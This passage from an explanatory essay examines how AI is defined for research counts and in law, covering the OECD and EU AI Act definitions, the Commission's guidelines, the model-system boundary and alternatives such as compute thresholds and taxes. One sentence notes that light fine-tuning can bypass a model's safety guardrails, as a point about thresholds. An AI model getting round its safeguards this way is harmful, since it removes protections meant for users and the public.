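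Respondents sometimes agreed with each other but not with the experts. One system predicts harmful drug interactions, and scientists then evaluate its predictions. Under Framework D, 76 per cent of respondents rated its autonomy as medium, while the experts rated it as low. The respondents arguably followed the form more closely, since the form defines medium autonomy as providing "predictions or recommendations for human action". Aiken considers accuracy the weaker measure because the experts sometimes disagreed.

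The study mostly tested how people classify AI systems, but it included a few items that weren't meant to count as AI, such as a US government list of goods subject to export controls. Respondents did poorly on these in the first round, even though they had a definition of an AI system based on the OECD's in front of them, so having an official definition was not enough to make people apply it consistently.

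### Repeating someone's judgement

Software gives more repeatable results than a panel of people. CSET published its code, so another team with the same papers can check the count. A critic who doesn't think robotics belongs in AI can remove that tag and see how far the total falls. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot meets Wang's definition can't measure the effect of their disagreement in this way.

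But the program can only repeat judgements people have already made. Dunham and colleagues acknowledge that labelling papers by hand would have raised "definitional questions we sidestepped" by using the archive's tags. The authors who chose those tags may have had motives besides accuracy, such as reaching more readers.

Murdick and colleagues want analysts to keep collecting experts' judgements so that the definition stays current, but a changing definition makes it harder to compare one year with another. If statisticians start tagging their work as machine learning because the label has become popular, the number of AI papers will rise even if the research hasn't changed. A fixed keyword list avoids that problem but works best for the period when it was written. CSET's keywords, chosen in 2019, had an F1 of 0.61 for papers from that year and did steadily worse on older ones.

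## Legal definitions and where they draw the line

A legal definition of AI is meant to make it possible to decide whether a particular firm has a particular duty, preferably before anyone goes to court. CSET could count AI papers in three ways and publish all three totals, but a court has to reach one decision, even if researchers would call the question open.

The European Union's AI Act applies its rules for AI systems only to products that meet the definition in Article 3(1), which has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Act imposes no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems, because its bans, high-risk rules and transparency rules cover only certain uses. For example, a spam filter that has learned from labelled mail is an AI system under EU law, but that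 classification alone creates almost no duties for its maker.

Sun and colleagues recommend this layered design to legislators, with a statute that sets the outer boundary and leaves detailed categories to texts that officials can revise more easily. A loose definition then does less damage than it would in a law that applied the same duties to every AI system.

### From a textbook to a statute

Most official definitions of AI systems come from a few sources. Sun and colleagues trace the main line back to Russell and Norvig's concept of an agent that perceives its surroundings, reasons and acts.

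| Date | Text | Link to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Russell and Norvig's textbook, third edition | Starting point |
| 2019 | OECD scoping report and Recommendation | The report names the textbook as its basis |
| 2021 | The Commission's proposed AI Act | Adapts the OECD's 2019 wording |
| 2022 | ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms | Refers to the OECD's 2019 report in an annex |
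| 2023 | Risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Credits both the OECD and ISO for its definition |
| November 2023 | Revised OECD definition | Drafted with the EU's law in view |
| 2024 | Final AI Act | Follows the revised OECD wording closely |

The link to ISO is the weakest because it is based on an annex about the system life cycle, and ISO already had its own general definition of a model.

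The OECD's Council revised its definition on 8 November 2023, according to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The revision added "content" to the possible outputs, which had been predictions, recommendations and decisions, and allowed a system's objectives to be implicit. The OECD wanted the definition to stay accurate for generative AI, since a language model produces text and nobody states the goal of each reply in advance. Sun and colleagues cite the new wording by the date of the explanatory memorandum, which the OECD published on 5 March 2024 (OECD, 2024).

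The OECD wrote its updated definition partly for the EU. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the OECD expected the new wording to go into the AI Act, and Sun and colleagues quote a similar statement from the memorandum. EU legislators then adopted nearly the same words. The two texts agree because their drafters were following each other's work, so the agreement is poor evidence that the wording is right.

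Drafters copied the phrase "infers how to generate outputs", so its wide use is not a good reason to think it picks out something real. It would be if drafters in several countries had each started from their own list of products to regulate and arrived at the same phrase. Copying can also spread faults. The OECD's 2019 report describes an AI system as consisting of sensors, operational logic and actuators, the parts that carry out actions. A program that calculates credit scores has no actuator of its own, so it qualifies only if the bank employee who approves the loan counts as part of the system. The report's diagram allows this, but few people would describe bank staff that way. Sun and colleagues see the same uncertainty about people's role in later years, when it became common to call such programs AI with a low level of autonomy.

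Copying still helps firms that sell in several countries, because they can assess a product once if the definitions match. But the OECD wrote its definition for a non-binding recommendation, and the memorandum says that it "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility". The AI Act uses nearly the same wording to determine who has legal duties.

### Article 3(1), element by element

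Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission divides this definition into seven elements.

| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
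|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum and even biological computers | People working without machines |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Can produce an output that no person has exactly specified | Fully manual tools |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional, because of the word "may" | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that developers encode, or that someone could deduce from the system's behaviour | Hardly anything |
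| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or reasons from knowledge that people have encoded | Software that only carries out rules people wrote |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad categories of output | Very little, since ordinary software produces these too |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, data flows or other software | Hardly anything |

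The definition relies almost entirely on its fifth element, inference, to separate AI from other systems. A pocket calculator is machine-based, works out its answer without help and can influence what someone decides to buy, so inference is the only element that clearly excludes it.

The Commission also gives "infers" an unusual meaning. It reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, when a training procedure derives a spam filter from labelled mail, for example, and not to the ordinary sense in which the finished filter infers a label for a new message. A system therefore doesn't have to keep learning once people are using it. Wang's definition of intelligence requires continued learning, so a program can be an AI system under EU law without being intelligent in Wang's sense.

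### Four programs under the definition

Suppose a small business uses a spreadsheet formula to add tax to a price, and a linear regression that fits a straight line to past rents and predicts the rent of a new flat. A clinic uses an expert system with rules written by doctors. The business and the clinic both use a chatbot based on a language model.

| Program | AI system? | The Commission's reason | Difficulty |
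|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | No | Follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling | A longer formula can copy an expert system |
| Linear regression | Apparently not | Doesn't go beyond "basic data processing" | Fits the Commission's description of supervised learning |
| Expert system | Usually yes | Draws conclusions from encoded knowledge | People wrote all its rules |
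| Chatbot | Yes | Learned from data and generates content | A chatbot with a fixed menu of replies would probably be excluded |

The result for linear regression is the hardest to defend. The Commission describes a supervised learning system as one that receives examples paired with correct answers, learns a mapping and applies it to new cases. The rent program does all of this. The Commission accepts that such models can infer, but excludes them in a passage about "well established optimisation methods". That passage could refer to regression itself or only to software that speeds it up, though the Commission's reason seems to apply to both.

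The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a method is only basic data processing. This nearly turns the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling something AI once it works, into a legal test. It is a poor test because spam filters have also been used for many years, and the Commission gives one as an example of an AI system.

The Commission also excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Taken literally, this exclusion depends on results, so a neural network that forecasts no better than an average isn't an AI system until its developers improve it. An inspector would have to compare the network's forecasts with the average before knowing whether the law applied.

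Expert systems raise the opposite difficulty. An explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". People write an expert system's rules, yet the Commission counts early medical diagnosis systems as AI, probably because the software combines the rules itself. One rule might be that fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and another that suspected meningitis needs urgent referral. The program can combine them to recommend a referral, although neither rule alone links the symptoms to referral. A doctor could get the same recommendation from a spreadsheet formula that checks for both symptoms, but the formula would not be an AI system. The Commission also mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different.

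The Commission is also unclear about chess programs. It counts search among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead on the assumption that the opponent will choose the best reply. Deep Blue, one of the best-known products of AI research, relied heavily on this kind of search, so it might not be an AI system under EU law.

The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on 6 February 2025 and adopted the final text on 29 July. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to update the guidelines as new cases arise, and it warns against applying the definition mechanically. That is sensible when the technology changes quickly, but it means that an official without technical training often can't tell from the text alone whether a system meets the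 definition. Sun and colleagues think a good legal definition should make this possible.

### The 2026 amendment

EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this definition. The amending regulation of 8 July, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to Article 3(1).

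The lawmakers changed the scope of the high-risk rules instead. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), a system used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that suggests recipes on an oven's screen is still an AI system but not a safety component, while software whose failure could overheat the oven would be one.

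The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. That is fair as far as the definition is concerned, because a firm that wasn't sure whether its regression was an AI system still has no clearer answer.

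### Where the model ends and the system begins

A firm may know that its product contains AI but not which duties it has under the AI Act. The Act sets different duties for providers of high-risk AI systems and providers of general-purpose AI models, and a firm that modifies someone else's system or model can become a provider too. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" itself.

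Developers also use "model" and "system" loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the finished product.

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the OECD changing what it meant by "model". When a self-driving car approaches a cyclist, one component might predict where the cyclist will be in two seconds, while another decides whether to brake.

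| OECD text | What "model" means | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A representation of the system's environment | The component that predicts |
| 2022 | A representation in the text, but the part that turns inputs into outputs in the diagram | The component that predicts in the text, the one that decides in the diagram |
| 2024 | A core component that makes inferences, which can be any function from inputs to outputs | Either |

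In 2019 the OECD used "operational logic", a term separate from "model", for the part of an AI system that makes decisions. In 2022 it replaced that term with "AI model" in its diagram. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD then recognised that some systems learn what to do without representing how their environment works, so they have no model in the 2019 sense. It widened the meaning of "model" to include them. In its 2024 memorandum, the OECD acknowledges that people interpret "model" differently.

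Language models fit the newer meaning better. After its first stage of training, a model represents the text it learned from. Later training makes it less like that text, for instance by reducing offensive language, but nobody thinks this makes it less of a model.

Sun and colleagues propose two definitions of a model. Their conceptual definition is the reasoning or knowledge core of the system. Their operational definition, for neural networks, is the trained parameters and architecture described earlier. To develop the operational definition, they checked the parts of a chatbot against the OECD's 2024 description and simplified the result to a test in which a part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They added the architecture because parameters can't produce anything without a specification of how to use them.

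A chatbot's weights pass this test, and so does a fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to an existing model. A stored system prompt and a database that the chatbot searches don't pass, because they contain no trained parameters. Filters that block harmful replies are harder to classify, since some consist of fixed rules and others are trained. Sun and colleagues count trained filters as part of the model in some cases, but elsewhere treat output filters as system components. Calling a separately trained filter a second model would be simpler, and their definition of a system allows it.

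The operational definition is narrow. An expert system can be an AI system under the Act, but it has no trained parameters, so under this definition it contains no model. Sun and colleagues accept this because they think neural networks are the systems that most need regulation.

They apply the definition to AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content came from another company's language model, which their app used. The court considered how they had used the model, including their changes to the system prompts and their safety settings. These are part of the system rather than the model, so the proposed definition would also assign responsibility to the app's developers. The court did not use the definition, so the case is evidence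 only that the definition fits a court's reasoning. The developers had appealed by January 2026.

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT is harder to resolve. The data protection authority restricted the service, but it also objected to OpenAI's use of personal data in training, which had already affected the model's parameters. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures and user rights, and didn't say publicly whether it had removed the data. A regulator can use the boundary to locate the problem in the model, but not to work out how to remove one person's data from a trained network.

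### Definitions in other countries

The United States has used much broader definitions, such as the list of alternatives in the 2018 defence act. Sun and colleagues quote another, from a 2023 executive order that the White House has since withdrawn. The order defined an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that "operates in whole or in part using AI", so an entire accounting package would qualify if it had one small AI feature. The order also described AI models as using "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques", so a linear regression would have been more likely to count as AI than it is under the Commission's guidelines.

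South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception and judgement. Like many of the policy documents that Krafft and colleagues studied, it compares machines with people. The clinic's expert system easily fits this definition because it reproduces a doctor's reasoning. The rent program is a less certain case because an official would have to decide whether fitting a line is learning in the human sense.

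China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to a narrower group of products. They define the technology as models and related techniques that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. That clearly covers the chatbot but almost certainly not the rent program, which produces only a number.

These definitions can differ without any being wrong, because each sets the scope of different rules. A broad definition suited the US Department of Defense, but a law that used it to impose duties on every provider would be expensive for firms that make ordinary software.

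### Regulating without defining AI

Some legal scholars would prefer to avoid the term "AI". Jonas Schuett argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that existing definitions of AI don't meet the most important requirements for legal definitions. He thinks policymakers should start with the risks they want to reduce and define what causes them. The causes could be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physical interaction with the environment. *AI or More?* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021) makes a related criticism of the draft AI Act, that the EU was proposing to regulate "an unspecified object (AI)".

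The AI Act defines biometric identification without mentioning AI, as the automated recognition of people's physical or behavioural features in order to establish who they are. But it requires an emotion recognition system to be "an AI system". Suppose a call centre uses a fixed formula to estimate callers' anger from the pitch of their voices. The Act's definition of emotion recognition probably excludes this program, although callers may object to it as much as they would to an AI system that did the same thing. A definition that didn't mention AI would include it.

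The main objection to Schuett's approach is that legislators would need many definitions instead of one, each with its own borderline cases. A system's technique alone is a poor guide to its risk, since the same learning method can sort mail or select military targets. Defining systems by application alone is too crude if the law treats all facial recognition the same, whether someone is unlocking a phone or the police are scanning a crowd. A list of known risks can also miss new ones, which is a reason to keep a broad definition available.

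Many governments use both. Verdict reports that most countries with AI legislation favour a risk-based approach, while the UK regulates sector by sector and Japan relies on principles. A sectoral regulator has less need for a general definition of AI. A medical device regulator, for example, can ask whether a diagnostic program is safe without first deciding whether it is AI.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU defines general-purpose models by their capabilities, as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Capabilities are more closely tied to a model's usefulness or danger than its technique is. But someone has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as competent, as with definitions of AGI. A model's test results can also depend on the software around it, as they did when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra.

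Computing power is easier to check, because developers can record how much they use. Sun and colleagues describe a Commission guideline under which a modification may create a new model if it uses a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 300 units, a firm that used 100 to adapt the model might become the provider of a new one, while a firm that used one unit would not. But a small amount of fine-tuning can bypass a model's safety guardrails, and a much larger amount may change little, so the firm that used one unit could have created the greater danger. A fixed threshold also becomes less informative as training runs grow.

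Taxes can avoid the definition more completely. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a government can tax measurable activities without defining AI. Virginia's lawmakers, for example, have approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use, which utilities already measure. But such a tax can also fall on a data centre that only hosts ordinary websites. A legislature that wanted to tax only AI would still need a definition. It would have to decide, for instance, whether electricity used for search results is AI-related when those results indirectly generate data for training AI models.
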